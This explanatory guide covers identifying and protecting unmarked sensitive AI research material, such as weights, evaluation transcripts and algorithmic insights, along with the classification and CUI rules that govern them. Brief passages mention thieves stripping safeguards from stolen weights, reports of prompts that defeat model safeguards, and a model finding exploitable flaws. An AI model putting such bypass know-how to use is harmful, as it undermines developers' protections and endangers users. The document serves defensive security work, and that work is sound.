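# Finding and protecting sensitive AI research material that was never marked as sensitive

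## What unmarked sensitive material is and how it comes about

Organisations that build and test artificial intelligence (AI) accumulate many files, including trained models, test logs, code, design notes and years of chat messages. Some of these files would help an attacker or a rival state if they got out. The usual safeguard begins with a marking, a label that states how sensitive a file or record is and who may see it. Unmarked material is any file or record without such a label, whether or not anyone ever assessed it. Much of it is harmless, but the rest is hard to protect because staff have no reason to restrict a file that nobody has recognised as sensitive.

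### Weights, evaluation results and technical documents

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or modify it. A model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during and after training, so one model may leave many sets of weights on different machines.

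One example is a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer Anthropic released in April 2026 only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start, which they would lose if someone stole the checkpoint. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026), so the thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. Anthropic could not recall the copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes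 how people who download openly published weights can alter and host them where the developer can't see, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says stolen weights are expected to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations.

Not all weights are sensitive. Some developers publish theirs on purpose, and more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have signed a letter defending the practice. A checkpoint's sensitivity depends on how much its holder can do with it that they couldn't do with models anyone can download. That advantage shrinks over time. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that published models lag the leading closed ones by six months to a year.

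Evaluation results are the scores, transcripts, test tasks, prompting methods and failure logs that come from testing what a model can do. A table of scores may be of little use to an attacker, but the transcript behind a score can contain a usable attack. In the Mythos Preview tests, staff gave the model a software project in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. A successful run ended with a bug report that included a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce it.

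One of those reports concerns a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' systems apart on shared cloud hardware. The flaw lets a malicious customer's system write to the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues judged it easy to turn into an attack that crashes the host, although the model did not manage to build a more serious one. Because nobody had patched the flaw, they withheld the product's name and published only a hash, a short digital fingerprint that will let them prove later what they had found. They faced the same problem with nearly all the vulnerabilities from the tests, since over 99% were still unpatched.

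Technical documents include research notes, design papers, code and mathematical write-ups. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing encryption at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A write-up of such a discovery is about as small as a dangerous file can be. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a working method would let them read it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the companies themselves have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so a thief might steal the method from them.

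It is uncertain how much harm the present discoveries could do. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic's theoretical attack on two newer encryption standards, the only discovery a company had made public that week, would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

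Other technical documents record an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026). The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who obtained this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made each model they trained later markedly more useful. Using an insight takes computing power, data and engineers, but a thief without these could still sell it to someone who has them.

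### Three cases that look alike in a file system

Suppose a shared folder holds three unlabelled test transcripts. A security officer read the first and judged it harmless. Nobody read the second. The officer cleared the third under a rule that restricted transcripts only if the model completed an attack unaided, but the organisation has since extended that rule to partial successes.

The folder lists each file's name, size and date, none of which shows how the three transcripts differ. The first can stay where it is and doesn't need to be read again. The second needs a first assessment. The third needs a new assessment and is probably the easiest to miss, because its approval is logged somewhere and a search for unassessed files will skip it.

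An organisation can tell the cases apart only if it has a record of the decision that includes the date, the version of the rule and the name of the person who decided. One easy remedy is to mark harmless files too, with a label such as "assessed, no restriction" and the rule that applied. When the rule changes, the organisation can then find every decision made under the old one. Where no such records survive, the cautious course is to treat the whole folder as never assessed. Someone then has to read the files, but the organisation does not have to lock every file in the meantime.

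### How sensitive material ends up unmarked

Sensitive material most commonly goes unmarked because it is older than the labelling rules. Research groups tend to start with open internal sharing and adopt formal labels later, and a new rule often covers only what staff write from then on. Even RAND's scheme for protecting insights introduces formal sensitivity classification only at the third of its five levels, so a company could meet the first two while still holding years of unlabelled research.

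OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an example of how widely older records can spread. Five people familiar with its practices said it had kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Most of its code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. By late 2023 an outsider had broken in and taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. It also says it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. The sources did not discuss labels, so we can't tell from their account how much of the material was unmarked.

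A file can also become sensitive while it sits untouched, because models or attackers improve. Anthropic ran the same experiment on two of its models, asking each to turn patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. An assessor who read the logs of the earlier Opus 4.6 test could reasonably have left them unmarked, but the tasks and instructions in such logs become more useful to an attacker once a model can carry them out.

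Better tools for attackers also increase the sensitivity of material that was once protected by its bulk. OpenAI's repository was dense and complicated, which may have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now sift that much text, as NDTV notes. Material can also become less sensitive. A report of a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the fix, and Anthropic says 629 of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed are now patched. An insight may keep its value for weeks or years, depending on how soon somebody else finds it.

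Some files are sensitive only in combination, an effect known as aggregation. An assessor who reviews each file separately can therefore judge every one correctly and still leave the collection unprotected.

Sensitive material can also go unmarked because nobody is responsible for marking it. Most AI research is done without any general duty to label it, and private developers' security commitments are largely voluntary, as a separate report by RAND observes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some companies have made no public commitments at all. Outside frameworks deliberately leave the decision to each organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, describe what it would take to protect a given insight, but not which insights deserve protection. Unless the organisation names someone to decide, the choice falls to whichever researcher writes the material down,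 who may have neither the authority nor the instructions to restrict it.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests what can happen when people disagree about which material is sensitive. In 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for violating what it called "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The public accounts conflict and do not establish whether the material was labeled. If each disputed item had carried a label, both sides could at least have referred to it in their arguments.

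The last cause is a storage tool setting that makes new files public by default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that such a setting left close to 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files publicly accessible. With this default, a file that someone forgets to restrict is as exposed as one they chose to share. Nobody has to assess the file's sensitivity, so there may be no label and no record that anyone considered one.

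These causes often overlap in a single file, but each calls for a different search. Searching by creation date finds records older than a rule, and auditing sharing settings finds files left open by default, but neither finds a file whose contents became dangerous only recently.

### What a marking can and cannot do

People often confuse four terms that describe the remedy. Classification means comparing an item with a set of criteria and assigning it to a category of sensitivity. (Governments use the word more narrowly, for information they have formally designated secret under national security rules.) Marking means recording that category on the item. Access control is the mechanism, in software or at a door, that allows only some people and programs to reach an item. Retrospective review means examining existing records to decide whether they need protection they do not have.

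A marking protects material only if people or software act on it. In early 2026 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarised emails labelled confidential, even though their owners had also set up data-loss-prevention rules, which are meant to stop software from using or passing on protected content. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the fault. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) attributed it to a code error that let the assistant pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, even though the label was the same.

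This is why the RAND scheme pairs document labels with file system restrictions that control what a person or program can read or write. Sometimes a person has to do the enforcing. When Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including "model architectures". That instruction depends on how well each employee can recognise a model architecture in an ordinary conversation or a half-finished note. Some insights are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call, where there is no file to label.

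Access control can also protect unmarked material, such as a model checkpoint, but only while it stays in the restricted store. If someone with legitimate access copies the checkpoint to another machine to run an experiment, the store's restrictions no longer apply, and nothing on the copy warns the next person that it is sensitive. A label that travels with the file solves this, provided the receiving system reads it.

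### The order of the work

To find and protect unmarked material, an organisation first sets criteria for what counts as sensitive, because two reviewers without a shared standard will disagree about the same transcript. It then checks which laws and official marking schemes apply. These may already decide some cases, and they may limit who can read certain files during the review.

Next the organisation locates its stores and the copies in them, because a search covers only the places it is run on. Searching reduces the collection to few enough records for people to read, and reviewers decide which of those need protection. The organisation then restricts access to them and, last, decides what it can release. The one good reason to break this sequence is finding a store of research files open to the public by mistake, which needs closing at once, before anybody has worked out what is in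 it. Whenever the criteria change, reviewers recheck the files cleared under the old ones.

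## Deciding what counts as sensitive

Reviewers need written criteria because they can interpret "sensitive" very differently. Almost any technical file could help somebody do harm, so a reviewer who asks whether misuse is possible will restrict nearly everything, while one who asks whether it is likely will restrict very little. A sensitivity guide gives reviewers a few narrow questions and specifies which answers lead to which label. It covers only cases where the organisation has a choice, because legal duties override the organisation's judgement.

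### A guide that fits on one page

The guide below has five tests. The cut-offs are invented for illustration, and each organisation would set its own.

| Test | Question for the reviewer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Could a competent outsider get the same help from public sources within a week? | Yes, or no |
| User | Who is the least-equipped person or group that could use it? | A small team or one person, or only an organisation that can train large models |
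| Severity | What is the worst harm it could plausibly contribute to? | Minor: embarrassment or a cost the organisation can absorb. Serious: a break-in, a spoiled safety test, or a rival saving months of work. Extreme: many deaths or the failure of an essential service |
| Useful life | When will it stop being useful to an attacker or rival? | A date, or an event such as a software fix |
| Cost of restriction | Who needs it, either for their work or to check a safety claim? | Named teams or outside reviewers |

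An item that adds nothing to what is public, or that could do only minor harm, gets the label "assessed, no restriction". If it could do serious harm but only a large organisation could use it, the label is "restricted" and a named team keeps access. If a small team could do serious harm with it, the label is "highly restricted" and only named individuals keep access. Anything that could contribute to extreme harm is also "highly restricted", no matter who could use it.

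An item's useful life determines the date of its next review. The cost test shows who should keep access or receive a redacted copy, but it does not lower the label. Only the guide's owner can lower the label, and they must give a written reason. "No restriction" means staff can share the item inside the organisation, but publishing it requires a separate decision.

The addition test comes first because it clears harmless items fastest. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center that has not yet been peer-reviewed, opens with a similar shortcut. Researchers first say whether their project is likely to produce hazardous information, and if not, they skip the follow-up questions about harm. In the addition test, reviewers should compare the item with its best public substitute, because a topic can be public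 while the useful part is not. For example, published papers may describe how to make a model search for software flaws, but a tested script that does it could still save an attacker weeks.

The user test is about using an item, which can take far more or far fewer resources than stealing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by the resources behind a theft, from one person with several days and up to $1,000 to an operation with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. These classes help a security team choose protection but are little help in judging who could use an item, because a lone hacker who steals a recipe for training a large model can do little with it except sell it. But individuals could use techniques applied after training to strengthen models anyone can download, because prompting methods, fine-tuning (further training on a small set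 of examples) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) are cheap enough for them.

Severity is harder to define precisely, so the guide describes outcomes instead of using a numerical scale. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by contrast, researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and look up the pair in a five-by-five grid. For example, the advice for a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is to continue the research but publish it without the methodology or sensitive datasets.

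The working paper acknowledges that such grids handle rare catastrophes badly, because chances of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same band. For a hypothetical event that would harm a million people, the expected number harmed is 100 at 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%, yet both get the same score. The one-page guide avoids this by leaving out likelihood when the harm is extreme, but as a result it will restrict some items that would never have hurt anyone.

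The longer forms are still useful for disputed items and new projects. The initial questions take up to half an hour and the detailed ones about an hour, which is reasonable for one item or project, but 1,000 old files would need some 1,500 hours. The working paper also provides for a panel of internal and outside experts to give a second opinion on difficult cases. An organisation could send every "extreme" answer to this panel.

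Before anyone relies on the guide, two people should label the same files separately and compare the results. A high percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two reviewers who each restricted 10% of the files at random would still agree on about 82% of them, mostly files that both left unrestricted. The trial should therefore include plenty of sensitive files. Where the reviewers disagree, the owner of the guide can add the file as a worked example, with the correct label and the reason for it.

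### Six properties of an algorithmic insight

For algorithmic insights, reviewers can get some help from six properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list:

- Size is how much information the insight contains. A few lines of pseudocode are easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs.
- Medium is where the insight exists, for example in code, slides, model weights or a researcher's memory.
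- Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the behaviour of a product. They may notice a new kind of model at once but never detect a subtle training trick.
- Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks.
- Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable before the field moves past it or someone else discovers it.

Only half of these help reviewers decide whether an insight is sensitive. Transferability affects how much harm a theft could do, and shelf life is how long the insight stays useful. Observability matters for the addition test, since there is little point in hiding what customers can infer from the product. Size, access and medium mostly affect how hard the insight is to protect, which reviewers should not confuse with how much it matters. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models was transformative,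 yet it could be explained in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

The security framework leaves the organisation to decide what to protect. The organisation has to weigh each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. It also has to consider how likely others are to find the insight independently and how fast it thinks AI should advance. Leaving the decision to the organisation is defensible because people disagree about whether spreading general improvements in AI is good or bad for society.

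The same training recipe may exist as code, as a design document and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Two reviewers who see different forms of it could easily label it differently. The guide should therefore have an annex that names each protected insight and describes the forms it takes, so that a chat message explaining the recipe gets the same label as the code. Because the annex lists the organisation's best ideas, it is highly restricted too, but reviewers can work from the entries for their own area.

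### The parts of an evaluation result

Each part of an evaluation result needs its own label, because a single label for the whole folder would either restrict a harmless score or expose a usable attack. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates information from biology tests into tiers for the public, for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and for the few parties who need it to reduce a risk. The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to July 2026, lists no newer edition.

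Headline scores are usually safe to share. The forum's scheme puts accuracy figures and overall risk levels in the public tier, except when a finding confirms a new biological threat or an exploitable weakness.

The task set needs more protection. Under the scheme, a public report includes one example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus, while private test sets go only to developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them. An answer key can be sensitive even when it contains nothing dangerous, because a model trained on the answers will score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators sometimes put a canary, a unique string of text, into test files so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that reports mention any canary.

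Experts disagree most openly about the prompting method. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to get the best performance from a model, since outsiders cannot interpret a score without them. Others worried that the same techniques would help people misuse the model. The forum settled on sharing the details through trusted networks and suggested that developers could publish the hours they spent, or a general principle such as giving the model tools. Under the user test, a script that makes a freely available model much better at hacking should be highly restricted because one person could use it, while a note that testers gave the model a web browser can stay open.

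A full transcript usually contains the task, the prompting method and the model's answer, so it gets the strictest label that any of those parts would get. Splitting it up can allow the harmless parts to get a less strict label. Records of safeguard failures belong in the most private tier if they identify both the model and the method that defeated its safeguards. The forum allows wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. A statement that some model has a weakness can go to trusted networks sooner if it identifies neither the model nor the method.

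Several of these decisions depend on the result. Some experts told the forum that a developer who claims a model *cannot* do something dangerous should publish more than usual, because the evidence is less hazardous and outsiders need it to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level, but readers may then take missing details as a sign that the model can do the dangerous task.

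Developers' own policies are much less specific. Anthropic has promised to release key information about its evaluations "not including sensitive details", and OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, quotes both statements. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) aims to tell governments about a dangerous model, subject to "adequate confidentiality and security measures", and says the information "may include" evaluation results. The reviewers gave that developer 50% for sharing results because it kept discretion over what to send and did not commit to publishing evaluation reports.

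A developer can describe a test and withhold its contents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the biology tests for OpenAI's GPT-5, including one, marked "not published", on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. When details are withheld, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This gives readers some assurance without giving attackers the test. It also gives reviewers a better option than full access or none.

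### When harmless records add up

Three invented records show how aggregation works. They belong to a company that has found a way to train its models with less computing time. A budget sheet shows that the latest model used 40% less than its predecessor to match its test scores. In a ticket, the data team orders two mixtures of training text, A and B, and lists the contents of each. A configuration file sets training to switch from A to B when it is 70% complete.

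The budget sheet shows a saving but not its cause. The ticket lists ingredients but not how to use them, and the configuration file gives the timing but not the contents of A and B. Someone who has all three knows the whole method: what to train on, when to switch and how much computing it saves.

The company does not have to restrict all three. The ticket is the best one to restrict, since few people outside the data team need it and a rival without it would have to guess the contents of both mixtures, with a training run to check each guess. A rival who lacked only the configuration file could probably find the switching point by trying a handful of values.

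The annex can help reviewers notice such combinations by listing the facts an outsider would need to reconstruct each protected insight and the kinds of record that contain them. No list will cover every combination. Internal AI tools make the gaps more serious because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, a coding assistant with broad access may show users information they have no authority to see. For example, an employee who asked why the latest model was so cheap might get an answer assembled from all three files.

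### How high to set the threshold

The threshold is how dangerous an item has to look before reviewers restrict it. The main argument for a high threshold is that restriction prevents people from finding mistakes. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret the reported results of only one kind of biology evaluation, question-and-answer tests, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations and half of OpenAI's. The companies had published too little about the rest to show what the performance meant. Developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers could improve the methods.

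Secrecy can also protect the organisation while harming the public. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. This is why the guide counts embarrassment as minor harm. A file is not sensitive merely because it shows that a model is less safe than its developer claims.

One argument for a low threshold is that an organisation can lift a restriction later but cannot take back a leak. On this reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum recommends wider sharing only where there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. Assessors also underestimate what a determined reader can do with ordinary material. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals.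 The group built a basic laboratory and started growing the bacterium, but its plan to spread it on a large scale failed. The episode supports caution about detailed laboratory methods, but it is weaker evidence for restricting scientific work in general, since the literature was not enough to produce an attack.

The threshold for restricting material should depend on how much harm its release could do. If releasing a transcript could lead to many deaths, wrongly restricting it does far less harm than wrongly releasing it, especially if an independent evaluator can still read it. If release would only help a rival catch up a few months sooner, the harm to colleagues and outside reviewers from restricting it can easily be greater, so restriction should require a specific reason. Under the one-page guide, reviewers skip the user test when the possible harm is extreme and clear anything whose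 possible harm is minor.

### The guide applied to eight items

All eight items below are invented.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old checkpoint, weaker than models anyone can download | Restricted | It adds no capability, but it reveals an unpublished design that the company still uses. Only a large developer could exploit that. |
| Transcript of a biology evaluation in which the model corrects errors in work with a dangerous pathogen | Highly restricted | The possible harm is extreme. An independent evaluator gets the full text, and other staff get the score. |
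| Log of a training run that failed when a disk filled up | No restriction | The settings come from a published recipe, so the log adds nothing. |
| Slide deck explaining how the company cut its training costs | Restricted | It puts the budget figures, data mixtures and switching point in one place. A copy without the mixtures can go to all staff. |
| Table of scores on a public benchmark | No restriction | It shows how capable the model is but does not help anyone use it for harm. |
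| Answer key for a private hacking test | Restricted | Developers could train models on it and spoil a safety test. Review it when the test is retired. |
| Report of a prompt that defeats the safeguards on a released model | Highly restricted | One person with an account could use it to plan a break-in. Review it once the fix works. |
| Chat thread about a training method that a rival published last month | No restriction | It was sensitive until the rival's paper appeared, and now adds nothing. |

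Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the checkpoint. Someone who sees it as a working model will compare it with free alternatives and clear it. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so an engineer may restrict the same file. The guide needs an explicit instruction to apply the tests to a checkpoint twice, once for what the model can do and once for which techniques its weights could reveal.

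## What the law and official marking schemes cover

The sensitivity guide applies only where the law leaves an organisation a choice, so reviewers need to know which files the law already covers. In most AI laboratories, the law covers few files. Governments designed their marking schemes for their own information, and these schemes apply to a private laboratory mainly through its contracts. Some laws apply to everyone but cover only narrow subjects, such as nuclear weapons or exports.

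Reviewers can sort most files by asking whose information a law or marking scheme covers, whether it imposes duties on unmarked files, and whether it can apply to existing files.

| Regime | Whose information? | Duty without a marking? | After the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification | The US government's, including work done for it | Yes, once an official has assigned a level. Contractors and grantees must also protect material they believe needs one | Yes, with strict limits once the government has released the information |
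| US nuclear secrecy | Anyone's, as the government reads the law | Yes, from the moment of creation | No later decision is necessary |
| US policy on fundamental research | Federally funded researchers' | It creates no duty to protect | Agencies can review funded work for classification |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | The US government's, including what others hold for it | Yes | Yes. Agencies must review older records |
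| US export controls | That of anyone who exports a controlled item | Yes | Yes, until the owner publishes |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Providers of the most capable models | Yes | Yes, with extra time for older models |
| UK government classification | The UK government's, including what contractors hold for it | Yes, at a basic level | Yes |

### Classified information

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most US classified information. Under the order, only an official with classification authority can classify information, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must fall into a listed category, such as system vulnerabilities or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

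Information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, which excludes most private AI research. Suppose a laboratory pays for its own test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. The transcript stays outside the classification system, however dangerous it is. If the laboratory ran the same test under a contract with the Department of Energy, an official could classify the transcript, even if it were identical to the first.

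Once an official has assigned information a classification level, it keeps that level even if someone leaves off the other required markings. Classification begins with a decision, so this rule does not cover a file that no official has considered. The order's one provision for such files applies when a government employee, contractor, licensee or grantee produces something they believe needs classifying. They must protect it as the order requires and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. At a laboratory with government contracts, an employee's suspicion can therefore create a temporary legal duty to protect material before anyone has labelled it.

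Officials may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". How much this protects AI research depends on how people read "clearly related". A paper on why neural networks generalise is probably protected. A method for finding software flaws could come from equally basic work, but an official could easily connect it to national security. The order also requires officials to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

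The government can classify information late, but the requirements are stricter once the information has been released. If an agency has never released a document and someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency can still classify it, but must decide document by document, with the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official taking part in or directing the work. If the agency has already declassified and released the document, the agency head must personally approve reclassifying it in writing and find that doing so would prevent significant damage. The agency must also be able to reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. A research file that strangers have downloaded and copied would almost never meet that condition.

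Under the order, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards and that the separate items do not show. The three invented training records in the previous chapter would reveal a relationship only when combined, but they would fail the ownership condition because they belong to a private company.

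### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information secret from the moment it is created, without anyone deciding to classify it. The Act calls this information "restricted data" and defines it as data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret", and it stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. The government has read the Act as covering people who never worked for it and never saw a secret document.

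An AI laboratory could accidentally produce material that this law covers. If an evaluator asks a model about weapon design and the model works out a correct, unpublished detail, the transcript may contain restricted data, even though the file has no marking and nobody involved has a security clearance. A laboratory that wants to test for this kind of knowledge should first agree with the Department of Energy on who will run the test and where the results will go.

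The government tested its reading of the Act in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained restricted data no matter where he had found it, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. During the case, a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

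No appeals court ruled on whether the Act can constitutionally restrict what private people work out for themselves, so the case is weak authority for either side. The government was able to stop a publication for about six months, but it could not stop other people from reaching the same result. Under a "born secret" rule for AI, others would reach the same result more often, because far more people do AI research than design bombs. The rule would also be hard to define, because weapon design is a fairly narrow subject, whereas a technique that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at fixing code.

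### Fundamental research

President Reagan's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) protects the openness of fundamental research. It defines this as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government wants to control the results of federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, it must classify them. It may not impose other restrictions unless a statute provides for them. Agencies should decide whether classification is necessary before they award funding, and should review the work periodically.

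A university group's federally funded research on small language models fits the definition well. A company's unpublished training method does not, because the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work. The exception for statutes leaves room for export controls. A university reviewer can use the directive to question a restriction in a grant, but not to decide whether a particular transcript is dangerous.

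### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Agencies once used more than 100 markings for such material, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (2016), the part of the US National Archives that runs the CUI programme. The office's rule took effect on 14 November 2016 and replaced these markings with a single scheme. The change has been slow, and UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, set 1 September 2026 as the date for its move from the old "official use only" rules.

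The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) rule binds federal executive agencies directly and reaches companies, universities and other outsiders through agreements such as contracts, grants and licences. Information that an outsider creates or holds for the government can be CUI only if it falls into a category listed in the public CUI Registry. Information that an outsider keeps in its own systems is not CUI if it neither came from an agency nor was made for one.

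The rules could treat two copies of the same document differently, as with the encryption discoveries that AI companies disclosed to the NSA. The agency's copy of a write-up could be Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) if it fits a category on the CUI Registry, or an official might classify it. The company's original would stay outside the CUI rules unless the company did the work for the government, even though a thief could learn the same method from either copy.

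Where the rule applies, holders must follow the handling requirements for any information that qualifies, whether or not it is marked. During the public consultation, some commenters asked the Information Security Oversight Office to exempt outsiders who receive unmarked CUI. The office called the concern reasonable but refused, because recipients should already know from their agreements what types of information to expect. It accepted that a contractor is not responsible for an agency's failure to apply a marking. The contractor may still be responsible for how it then handles the information, for example if it puts an unlabelled government dataset on an open server.

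#### Records from before November 2016

The CUI rules are unusual in requiring a retrospective review. Section 2002.36 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers documents created before 14 November 2016. Read together with the sections it refers to, it gives agencies the following steps:

1. Review the documents and re-mark any that contain CUI.
2. If labelling each item is impractical, warn users in another obvious way, such as a notice on the login screen, a user agreement or a sign on the storage container.
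3. If re-marking would be excessively burdensome, ask the agency's senior official for CUI to waive it while the material stays within the agency.
4. When someone re-uses CUI from an old document, mark the new document, whether or not the old one carried a marking.

The office allowed waivers because some agencies hold millions of old items and would have had to assess them one at a time. An agency with a waiver can leave these items unlabelled but must still protect them, and the official who grants the waiver must record what other protection the agency will use. The waiver applies only within the agency, so staff must mark anything they send outside. The definition of re-use includes paraphrasing, so an official who summarises a 2014 test report in a new memo must mark the memo if the summary contains CUI.

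These provisions work less well for records that were never marked. The waiver for old material refers to stored information "with legacy markings", meaning the labels that agencies used before the CUI programme. A record that never had such a label seems to need the general marking waiver, which an agency can use only after designating the information as CUI. Somebody therefore has to recognise the record first. The regulation requires the review but gives no method for finding such records among millions of others.

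A short post from the Information Security Oversight Office, *CUI and re-marking legacy Information*, says agencies need not re-mark old records unless they re-use the information and share it outside the agency. The regulation requires marking on re-use and does not mention outside sharing. An agency that follows the post could leave internal memos unmarked in breach of the regulation, so the regulation is the safer guide.

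#### When a marking is missing

People who are permitted to handle CUI can challenge a missing marking as well as a wrong one. If they believe they have received unmarked CUI, they should notify the agency that sent it. That agency must acknowledge the challenge, estimate when it will reply, let the challenger explain their reasons and give contact details for the official who will decide. Challengers can remain anonymous, and the agency must protect them from retribution.

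While a challenge is pending, holders should keep to the level of control shown in the markings, but this rule offers little guidance for an unmarked item. If the disagreement reaches formal dispute resolution, the Information Security Oversight Office can specify how to handle the item. Until then, the cautious course is to treat it as CUI, because the duty to protect qualifying information does not depend on a label.

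The Information Security Oversight Office tightened its supervision in September 2026. *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026) requires agencies to tell all authorised holders how a challenge ended, so that everyone with a copy can correct it. Agencies must tell a prime contractor which government-supplied information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and how to identify CUI in material the contractor develops itself. They must also give all CUI a date or event after which its controls end, although in 2016 the office had declined to require a date on every item.

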